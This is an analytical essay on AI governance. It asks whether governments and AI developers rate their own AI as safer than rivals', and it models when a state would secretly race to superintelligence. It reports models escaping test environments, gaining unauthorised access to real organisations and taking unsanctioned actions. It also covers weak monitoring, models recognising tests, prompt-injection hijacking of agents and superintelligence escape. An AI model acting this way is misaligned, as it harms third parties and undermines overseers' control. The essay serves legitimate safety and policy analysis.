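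Trump's position hardened in September, when the heads of several leading AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown. He called their concerns "a hoax" and said that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world" (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). That is a very low estimate of the risk of losing control, and he did not limit it to American robots, so someone who believes it has no belief gap. Such a person also has no reason to fear a secret project of their own, which makes this remark worse for deterrence than the one about China.

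Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026) quotes a later statement more specific to the United States, a post in which Trump wrote that AI needed only "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which the country had "in spades". If the safeguard is the president's quality, countries with worse leaders are less safe, though Trump did not draw that conclusion about China. Chitwood's *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes more of the post, including his claim that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies".

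In June 2026 the US administration stopped Anthropic from offering two of its most advanced models for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that the administration had to use export control law, since no federal law deals specifically with AI safety. The episode shows that officials do not assume every American model is safe, although they were worried about misuse and not about the models acting on their own.

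But power over a company gives a government control over the company's AI only while the company can switch that AI off. An order to withdraw a model would achieve nothing against a superintelligence that had copied itself to computers elsewhere. A president who has seen such orders work has also had the kind of early success that strengthens the illusion of control.

Most other American statements are about being overtaken, which people can worry about without having any opinion on how well Chinese engineers control their systems. In the same September post Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-scale programme to build human-level general AI. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a memo in which Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities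 of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI.

### Does China have "virtually no controls"?

Trump's July remark was wrong about Chinese law. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules on training data and content. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which had registered 346 services by March 2025. Under a technical standard for these assessments, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

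However, these rules mostly govern what AI products show to the public and would do little to prevent loss of control. The 2023 rules exempt systems that a developer does not offer to the public in China. A superintelligence would probably exist inside a laboratory before anyone released it, and it could escape then.

American law was no stricter on this point. Garekar writes that a June 2026 executive order let companies decide whether to have the government review their new models. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but Congress had passed nothing comparable. So when Trump spoke, China regulated public AI services more heavily than the United States did, and neither national government had done much about dangerous systems still in development.

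In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, published tests comparing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American models. The testers gave AI agents ordinary tasks and planted malicious instructions in the material the agents had to read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents running on the American models.

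The agency belongs to a government that wants American AI to sell, and it tested whether outsiders could hijack an agent, not whether an agent could escape everyone's control. Still, the results would have given an official some reason to think Chinese developers were less careful. Such evidence can become outdated, though, and ten months later American models broke out of a test environment.

### What Chinese officials say

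Xi Jinping told a Politburo meeting in April 2025 that China must ensure AI is "safe, reliable and controllable", a phrase Chinese officials often use. Because the phrase describes a goal, its use doesn't show how difficult officials think that goal is to achieve.

*AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025 by a national standards committee under the guidance of China's Cyberspace Administration, lists loss of control among the risks of AI and includes preventing it among its principles. The first version, published a year earlier, warned that future systems might copy themselves, acquire outside resources and try to seize control from humans. Neither version exempts Chinese developers. The framework is not binding, and standards officials may take the danger more seriously than the Politburo does. But the Chinese state would be unlikely to publish a warning about the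 kind of AI its own companies build if it thought that only foreigners lose control of their systems.

Senior politicians have made the point more mildly. At Davos in January 2025, Chinese Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car, saying a driver cannot press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. He worried about reckless competition between countries, which by implication included China's part in it.

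Chinese complaints about American AI mostly concern exclusion. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. The Chinese government has also repeatedly criticised American restrictions on chip exports. These complaints resemble American fears of a rival's success, since China's government worries that the United States will get ahead and keep others out.

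In September 2026 Beijing could easily have called American AI dangerous, because the heads of American companies had just said publicly that their industry needed to slow down for safety. In the reply that Scribner quotes, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun instead complained that "fear-mongering, confrontation, competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. One reply is weak evidence, especially days before a state visit, but a government that had a large belief gap and wanted to advertise it would probably have answered differently.

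### Human control at two summits

Xi visited the White House later that month. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) quotes him as saying "We have both the capability and responsibility" to ensure that AI development "is always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took to mean without new guardrails.

Xi seems to have meant both countries by "we". Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026) reports that he urged them to build on their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other", and said that both sides should keep AI under human control. Taken literally, he was saying that the United States can control its AI. Xi was a guest and had reasons to be polite, but the remark is still the opposite of what one would expect from a belief gap. It is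 also overconfident if it covers superintelligence, since nobody in either country knows how to guarantee control of a superintelligence.

The two governments then announced a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but they used different terms for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The official Chinese list refers only to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents" (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). The White House uses "super intelligence" to cover ordinary AI products, so a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" need not discuss AI that far exceeds human ability.

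Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Agreeing to an incident channel still implies that something could go wrong on either side, since a government certain of its own control would want to receive warnings but would not expect to send any.

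Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into what it meant. The article also reports that Washington had tightened limits on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the meeting.

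The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. It resembles a narrower one from November 2024, in which Xi and President Biden said that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

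In these promises, a leader agrees not to delegate certain decisions to a machine, which assumes that the leader will still be able to choose. Losing control of AI means losing that ability. A state could keep humans in every military decision and still lose control of a superintelligence in a civilian laboratory that had no role in those decisions. Neither government's agreement to such a promise is therefore evidence that it fears losing control of its own AI.

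On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that a tipping point could be near at which AI improves itself without human direction, and he proposed an international compact on human control. His statement, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), did not single out any country's AI. A government that is not competing for first place may find it easier to speak this way, since it would lose less from a slowdown. Alternatively, fear of superintelligence could make governments less likely to try to build it.

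### Whom the public trusts

Officials may trust their own country's handling of AI more than a rival's if people generally do. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that in a survey of 25 countries, not including China, a median of 55 percent of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53 percent who trusted the European Union, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China.

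People trusted their own country to regulate AI far more than they trusted China, but national loyalty does not explain the whole pattern, because they trusted the European Union almost as much as their own governments. Trust in one's own country also varied widely, at 89 percent in India but only 22 percent in Greece. In the United States, where companies are most likely to build a superintelligence first, 44 percent trusted their country and 47 percent did not, so any overconfidence among officials in Washington about American AI did not come from the public.

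Trust in regulation is a poor substitute for an estimate of the risk of losing control. People who answered Pew's question may have been thinking of job losses, privacy or fake videos. Someone might even distrust China because they expect its government to control AI very well and use it for surveillance. The survey would count that person as distrustful, even though they think China is unlikely to lose control of its AI. Most of the 25 countries also have no company near the front of the field, so their citizens' trust in their own government is weak evidence of confidence in a home-grown superintelligence.

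### Do officials believe what they say?

Almost any government would claim to have its AI under control. Investors and voters want reassurance, and a leader who admitted to a 30 percent chance of catastrophe would give the project's opponents a strong argument. Suppose that a confident government would express confidence 95 percent of the time, and a privately worried one would do so 80 percent of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely should then respond to a confident statement by raising the probability that the government is truly confident from 50 to only 54 percent.

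Admissions are stronger evidence of what a government believes than assurances are. On the same assumptions, the worried government admits its worry 20 percent of the time and the confident one sounds worried 5 percent of the time, so an admission should raise the probability that the government is worried from 50 to 80 percent. The numbers are invented, but the asymmetry is real. It makes the American action plan and the Chinese framework better evidence than Trump's posts and Xi's assurances at the White House, because both documents acknowledge problems with the state's own AI. However, staff wrote them, and the staff who understand a risk may not be the people who decide whether to take it.

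Governments' actions can be better evidence of their views than their statements, but the evidence from American actions is mixed. Blocking the Anthropic models delayed an American company in the middle of a race, which suggests real concern. But Rendall and colleagues observe that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, though it was tightening them again by November. They also see nothing yet like the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. A government that firmly expected a Chinese superintelligence to dominate the world, or to escape and destroy it, would be very unlikely to sell China the chips to build one. The simplest explanation may be that Washington has no settled view.

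Leaders may also not have been thinking about loss of control when they spoke. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would help explain several of the American statements. The January memo treats imperfect alignment as a drawback of moving fast, like a new vehicle breaking down more often than the old one. The White House adopted "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, and Trump discussed the subject with Xi without settling what it was. Chinese officials' thinking may be no more developed. Paul Triolo, a critic of American chip controls, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that they knew by 2025 of the American idea that the first to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, but had probably not thought through what it implied. The "illusion" in Triolo's title is the belief that Washington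 can control China's progress, not that it can control AI.

Inattention explains the January memo better than it explains Trump's remarks in September. By then executives had plainly described the danger to the public, and Trump was responding to them when he said that machines would not take over. His denial still fits what Rendall and colleagues predict, but he had judged the danger rather than overlooked it, and new evidence might or might not change his judgment. In July, after the OpenAI incident, he had been willing to consider controls.

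A leader who has never considered the danger is no easier to deter than one who has considered it and feels safe. But inattention is not overconfidence, and statements by someone who has not thought about either side's risk are not evidence that they believe their own AI is safer than a rival's.

### Who tells the story of a race

American leaders may also be repeating what interested parties have told them about China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They find no public sign that China is racing, and they find that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. They write that some of those telling the story probably believe it, while others may be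 exaggerating deliberately, as groups with inside knowledge and something to gain have exaggerated foreign threats before.

The Cairo Review essay traces part of the story to researchers worried about AI safety, who proposed limiting access to computer chips to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. By 2022, Triolo argues, Washington think tanks and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had turned this proposal into a policy of slowing China down. On this account, fear of AI accidents helped produce a policy driven by fear of a rival's success. Officials can easily blend the two fears, so a statement about "dangerous" Chinese AI may express either.

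If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, American officials' statements about China reflect what companies tell them more than what they have worked out for themselves. But the story of a race is about Chinese ambition and ability, so by itself it would not make officials think Chinese AI is more likely to escape than American AI. The industry was also divided in September 2026. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a slowdown, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called the dangers overblown. Trump sided with Huang, dismissing the warnings in a live phone call while Huang was on stage at a conference. Lobbying therefore can't fully explain Trump's confidence, because he rejected AI companies' warnings about their own products.

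Companies can directly shape a government's estimate of the risk from its own country's AI, because they build the systems and run most of the tests. An official who wants to know whether an unreleased American model is under control will usually have to ask the company that made it. A government's confidence in its own AI may therefore often reflect how confident the developers are.

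## Do AI developers think their own projects safer than their competitors'?

A government whose confidence is based on what developers tell it will also adopt the developers' errors. Developers have put more of their opinions about one another in writing than governments have. Several of the leading AI companies were started because their founders did not trust an earlier company.

### Companies founded on distrust

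In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The year before, Google had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that aimed to build human-level AI. Altman, Musk and several researchers announced OpenAI that December. Their emails became public through Musk's later legal dispute with the company.

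In the emails, OpenAI's founders worried more about what DeepMind would do with a powerful AI than about DeepMind losing control of one. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk complaining in 2016 of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, recalled Musk's worry that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, "could create an AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human abilities or better). A dictator needs an AI that obeys, so the fear was that DeepMind would succeed. Most of what American officials have said about China expresses the same kind of fear.

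The same fear arose among OpenAI's founders in 2017, when Musk wanted to run the laboratory. Brockman and Sutskever warned him in an email that the planned structure offered a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports.

One exchange comes closer to showing a belief gap. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing OpenAI's research might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous, with enough hardware, to build the unsafe kind. Musk agreed. Both were imagining an accident at someone else's lab. They may have been right, since an unscrupulous developer is probably more careless than a scrupulous one. OpenAI's founders had also considered the risk from their own work. Two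 months earlier, Altman had proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the next year. Amodei has since said that the group wanted to put more weight on alignment as models grew, and that people who work on safety need leaders whose motives they trust. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that nobody yet knew how to make very powerful AI reliably safe, and that if the problem turned out to be unsolvable, its job would be to supply the evidence and raise the alarm. This suggests that Anthropic does not think its own AI is harmless, but it does present itself as a better custodian than others. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it described its existence as a bet that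 safety-focused developers should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming regardless.

Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful models. At the company's launch that July, he said he would still prefer a pause but did not think one was realistic. He had come to regard OpenAI as beholden to its investor Microsoft. OpenAI's founders disagreed, writing in a post quoted by Fortune (2024) that Musk "told us we would fail, started a competitor, and then sued us".

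Musk also had a theory of why xAI's systems would be safe. He argued that an AI built to understand the universe would want to keep humanity around because people are an interesting part of it. This is a bolder claim than Anthropic's, because it concerns how the AI will behave and not just how careful its makers are. It is also weak, because a superintelligence that found people interesting might treat them as specimens.

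None of this proves overplacement. Each new laboratory could have been safer than the one before, if OpenAI's founders were right about DeepMind and Anthropic's founders were right about OpenAI. The claims conflict only when two companies each believe they are the safer one, as Anthropic and xAI appear to. Even if each new laboratory was safer, there would be several companies racing where there had been one, and the safest of them could still face a serious risk.

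The founders were also self-selected. Someone who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence is unlikely to start a company to build one, so the people who choose to enter the field will tend to already trust their own ability to control AI, like the people who picked the box they already thought lucky.

### The case for careful developers at the frontier

In October 2026, Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy in a reply to criticism from Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate (reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). He calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a company that shows how to build AI responsibly puts pressure on the rest of the industry to do the same. He argues that this pressure is much stronger if the company is at the frontier. As evidence of good faith, he listed things that had cost Anthropic money, including its support for a California safety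 law when AI regulation was unpopular, strong safeguards against biological weapons, and a delay in releasing its Mythos model.

If somebody is going to build superintelligence, a builder with a 10 percent chance of losing control is better than one with a 30 percent chance. But a developer that wrongly believed it was the careful one would find this argument just as convincing. Calvin's examples include a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Someone who believes this can treat going faster as a safety measure. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that remark and some other episodes better.

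The argument also assumes that others will build superintelligence anyway, which would be false under a working agreement. A state could then use Amodei's reasoning to justify racing in secret only if it suspected that others were cheating. Soviet officials seem to have justified their biological weapons programme by the same suspicion.

### What outside assessors found

Developers publish assessments of their own risks, and outsiders have begun to check them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, has reviewed several of Anthropic's.

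Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from "very low" in the previous report. One of its arguments was that experience with earlier Anthropic models made severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. This resembles the reasoning of the New Jersey residents who took the absence of trouble so far as a sign of safety. Unlike them, Anthropic acknowledged the weakness in its argument, listing among the limitations that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

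In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk from its July models. But they credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and much less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

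The reason for agreeing matters more here than the agreement. Suppose the risk is the chance that a model is misaligned multiplied by the chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. The numbers below are invented.

| | Chance of misalignment | Chance it could cause a catastrophe | Risk now | Risk if the AI could certainly cause one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor who trusts alignment training | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
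| Assessor who trusts the model's weakness | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 10% |

The two assessors agree exactly about the present model but differ tenfold about a superintelligence. If a government heard only that an independent evaluator had confirmed the low rating, it might take this as evidence that its developers have control, even though the evaluator had found little evidence that they do.

METR's other reviews of Anthropic were similar. In October 2025, METR (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by two earlier Claude models was low, again partly because the models were not very capable. Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research as very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this rating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated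 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR has mostly disputed how well Anthropic can know that the risk is low. In Moore and Healy's terms, this looks more like overprecision than overestimation.

METR's agreement is only partly independent evidence. It wrote the October review from Anthropic's internal report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR saw far more evidence for its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to the company,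 citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. If those ties have an effect, they should make METR lenient, so its criticisms deserve more weight than its agreement.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, so even independent reviewers would face this difficulty. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at the tests. Reviews of a single company also can't show whether it is safer than its competitors, because that would require asking several companies the same questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a step toward this, a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google,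 Meta and OpenAI.

### When containment failed

Developers' confidence that a test environment will contain a model is easier to check than their confidence about superintelligence, because it can be compared with what happens. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that they had misjudged whether a test environment would contain a model.

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published nine days later, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests.

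The search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, that staff found only in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. All four incidents happened in environments built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected.

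Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards in its released models, as is standard when testing what a model can do. This is sensible only if the test environment is sealed, so the decision shows that the company was confident it was. That confidence was mistaken, and in the case of the January incident, Anthropic took about seven months to find out.

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is only about one in 47,000, but if each run independently carries that risk, a developer that makes 141,000 runs has about a 95 percent chance of at least one failure. With a superintelligence, a single failure might be catastrophic.

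In other cases the model's behaviour was a surprise even though containment had not failed. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access for a security test. In nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Anthropic considers these actions much less severe and their effects minimal.

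Developers' explanations for such incidents have varied. In a letter to Congress, which it later walked back, Anthropic wrote that its incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. This resembles one way of disowning a nuclear accident that Downer identified, which is to say that the assessment was sound but people failed to follow the rules. Yet Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both the company's operational security and the models, which had shown motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (2026), Leah Siskind makes the opposite complaint, that companies talk about escapes as something the technology did to them, when people had chosen to lower the safety limits and had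 designed the containment that failed.

The incidents are good evidence that developers had overrated their containment, but poor evidence that they think their own projects safer than their competitors'. The factory workers Cook and Woods studied dismissed a fire at a sister plant as irrelevant, whereas Anthropic responded to a competitor's accident by looking for its own, published those it found and urged other companies to look too. OpenAI paused part of its model development, and Cotra notes that both companies reported slowing training by trial and reward. These steps took time in a race, so they are better evidence of what the companies feared than a press release would be.

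### Fearing the technology and trusting oneself

By September 2026, many of the people building advanced AI were saying publicly that they might lose control of it. In July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the American government to develop the means to control the pace of AI development. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei then said Anthropic and its rivals must slow down, and that Altman and Musk agreed.

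Senior researchers were blunter, and their warnings covered their own employers. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that "neither company is acting responsibly", in reference to Anthropic and OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

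So the leading American companies don't think that loss of control can only happen to other people, as the crude version of the objection claims. They may still have a belief gap. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best", and a person can hold all of these views at once.

A forecast about AI in general reveals little about the forecaster's own project. Imagine a researcher who thinks that their company has a 40 percent chance of building superintelligence first and a 5 percent risk of losing control if it does, while competitors have a 60 percent chance and a 15 percent risk:

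- overall risk = (0.4 × 5%) + (0.6 × 15%) = 11%

Two employees of an AI company can both announce an overall risk of 11 percent while disagreeing about whether the risk depends on who develops advanced AI first. One may put it at 11 percent whoever does, while the other thinks it is much lower if their own company does and higher if a rival does. Only the second employee has a belief gap, meaning a difference between their estimates for their own company and for its rivals.

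Calls for a slowdown are ambiguous in the same way. A developer might want everyone to slow down because it fears its own system, or because it thinks the race is making its competitors reckless. It might also be comfortable with a pause that preserved its lead. The companies' later actions don't show which motive they had. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic may not have been very frightened, or it may have been frightened but thought it would achieve nothing by stopping alone.

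A survey could separate these beliefs by asking developers for the probability that their own employer would lose control of a superintelligence and the probability that each competitor would. The best-known surveys don't include these questions. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 percent. The question was about AI in general, and many respondents did not work at companies that might build a superintelligence.

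Research on scientists in general gives some reason to expect AI developers to think their own projects safer than their competitors'. Amanda Lindkvist and colleagues surveyed 11,050 researchers in Sweden for *Bounded research ethicality* (2024). On average, the researchers rated themselves better than others in their field at following good research practice, and rated their own field better than other fields. They were judging honesty and care rather than control of a dangerous system, but a laboratory that claims to be more responsible than its rivals is largely claiming to be more honest and careful.

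Other findings on bias give mixed predictions about whether AI developers will think their own projects safer. People tend to grow fond of things they meet often, and engineers work with their own company's models all day. They have also put years of work into their methods, which makes it harder to conclude that the methods are failing. But they see failures that outsiders don't, and Moore and Healy's account predicts that visible difficulty will shrink the belief gap or reverse it. The alarm of September 2026, after a summer of incidents, fits that prediction. By the same reasoning, developers might relax after a long quiet period, whether or not the problem had become any easier.

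When worried employees leave, by contrast, a company's average estimate of its own risk falls. If five senior engineers put the risk at 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50 percent, their average is 20. If the most worried one resigns, the average falls to 12.5, although nobody has changed their mind and the system is no safer. In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. If they did, it might help public debate, but a government that later asked those companies about their risk would probably hear a lower number.

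A government may ignore its developers' warnings. President Trump dismissed them within days, so in September 2026 he was evidently less worried about American AI than many of the people making it. Even if the laboratories had estimated the risk accurately, that would not have made the government's estimate of the risk from its own country's AI accurate. A state that wanted to race in secret could also choose engineers who were not worried.

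## How far must a state underrate its own risk before it races in secret?

A state that staffs its AI project with engineers who are not worried will probably get a low estimate of its own risk, but it will race in secret only if that estimate falls below its break-even risk, the level at which secret racing and compliance look equally good. That level depends on how much the state values dominance, how bad it thinks losing control would be, and what happens if other states catch it.

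### A simple model of cheating

The model below is an original illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a state has signed an agreement that bans superintelligence and is deciding whether to build one in secret. Keeping the agreement is worth 0 to it. If it cheats, one of three things happens:

- With probability *q*, other states detect the project and stop it, and the state pays a penalty *F*.
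- If nobody detects the project, the state loses control of its AI with probability *p*, its own-risk estimate. This costs it *L*.
- Otherwise it keeps control and dominates its rivals, which is worth *W*.

The expected value of cheating is (1 − *q*)[(1 − *p*)*W* − *pL*] − *qF*. The break-even risk is the value of *p* that makes this equal to 0:

- break-even risk = [*W* − *qF*/(1 − *q*)] / (*W* + *L*)

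Let *W* be 100 and *L* be 900, so that losing control is nine times as bad as dominance is good. With no chance of detection, the break-even risk is 100/1,000, or 10 percent. With a 30 percent chance of detection and a penalty of 100, it falls to 5.7 percent.

Suppose the true risk is 20 percent. A state that believes it is 5 percent will cheat in both cases, while one that believes it is 8 percent will cheat only when there is no chance of detection. To cheat, a state has to underrate its risk by a factor of more than 2 when there is no chance of detection and more than 3.5 in the other case. If the true risk were 50 percent, the factors would be 5 and nearly 9.

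Errors of the smaller size are realistic. In Friedman's surveys, statements that officials thought 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. An error in the same proportion would turn a true risk of 20 percent into an estimate of about 6 percent, which is low enough that a state would cheat without detection but slightly too high for it to cheat with detection. Nobody knows whether officials' errors about superintelligence would be that large. If the true risk is 5 percent, even a state that estimates it correctly will cheat, with or without detection.

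The results depend heavily on how much worse losing control is than dominance is good. The table keeps *W* at 100 and changes *L*.

| Loss from losing control, as a multiple of the gain from dominance | Break-even risk with no detection | Break-even risk with a 30% chance of detection and a penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 28.6% |
| 4 | 20% | 11.4% |
| 9 | 10% | 5.7% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.6% |

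*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives the same break-even risks for the case without detection and draws a hopeful conclusion. Its author calls a multiple of nine conservative, since losing control probably means extinction, and finds 99 plausible. At a multiple of 99, a state would have to underrate a 20 percent risk by a factor of 20 before it cheated, and such overconfidence is much harder to believe.

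But the multiple has to reflect what leaders want. One reader of the post objected that for an individual leader, superintelligence could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. The author replied that few people in government think about life extension yet. A leader who did might value success about as much as they feared catastrophe, which would put the break-even risk near 50 percent. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10 percent or more, but their forecasts are about AI in general, not their own projects.

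Detection affects the break-even risk only if a penalty follows. If other states just stop the project, a state caught cheating is no worse off than if it had complied, so the break-even risk stays at 10 percent even when detection is 90 percent likely. With a penalty of 100, a 50 percent chance of detection deters even a state that is certain it will keep control.

Fear that is too weak to deter a state by itself still makes inspections more effective. With the same penalty, a state that estimates its own risk at 2 percent complies if the chance of detection is at least 44 percent. The required chance falls to 33 percent if the state estimates its risk at 5 percent, and to 17 percent if it estimates 8 percent. Fear and punishment together may therefore deter an overconfident state even when neither would be enough alone.

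### When the state suspects its rival

So far the state has assumed that its rival is complying. Let *r* be the probability the state assigns to the rival racing in secret and finishing unless someone beats it. Let *c* be the state's rival-risk estimate, and *D* the state's loss if the rival keeps control of its AI and dominates. For simplicity, we leave out detection and assume that the state will finish first if it races.

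Compliance is no longer worth 0, because the rival may be building a superintelligence that ends in either loss of control or domination. It is now worth −*r*[*cL* + (1 − *c*)*D*], and the break-even risk becomes:

- break-even risk = (*W* + *r*[*cL* + (1 − *c*)*D*]) / (*W* + *L*)

Let *D* be 100 and *r* be 30 percent. The state's break-even risk is 15.4 percent if it thinks a racing rival has a 10 percent chance of losing control, and 25 percent if it thinks that chance is 50 percent. A state that correctly puts its own risk at 20 percent will therefore comply at the lower estimate of its rival's risk and cheat at the higher one.

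This result depends on the assumption that the state would win. If it expects to beat a racing rival only half the time, the two break-even risks fall to 13.2 and 18.8 percent, so a state that correctly estimates its risk at 20 percent complies in both cases.

The belief gap has no effect on a state that trusts its rival to comply. If *r* is 0, the break-even risk is 10 percent whether the state thinks its rival is careful or reckless. The LessWrong post shows something similar about domination, that how bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the break-even risk when the other side is sure to hold back. The state's beliefs about how careful its rival is and how bad losing would be both begin to matter as soon as it doubts that the rival will comply.

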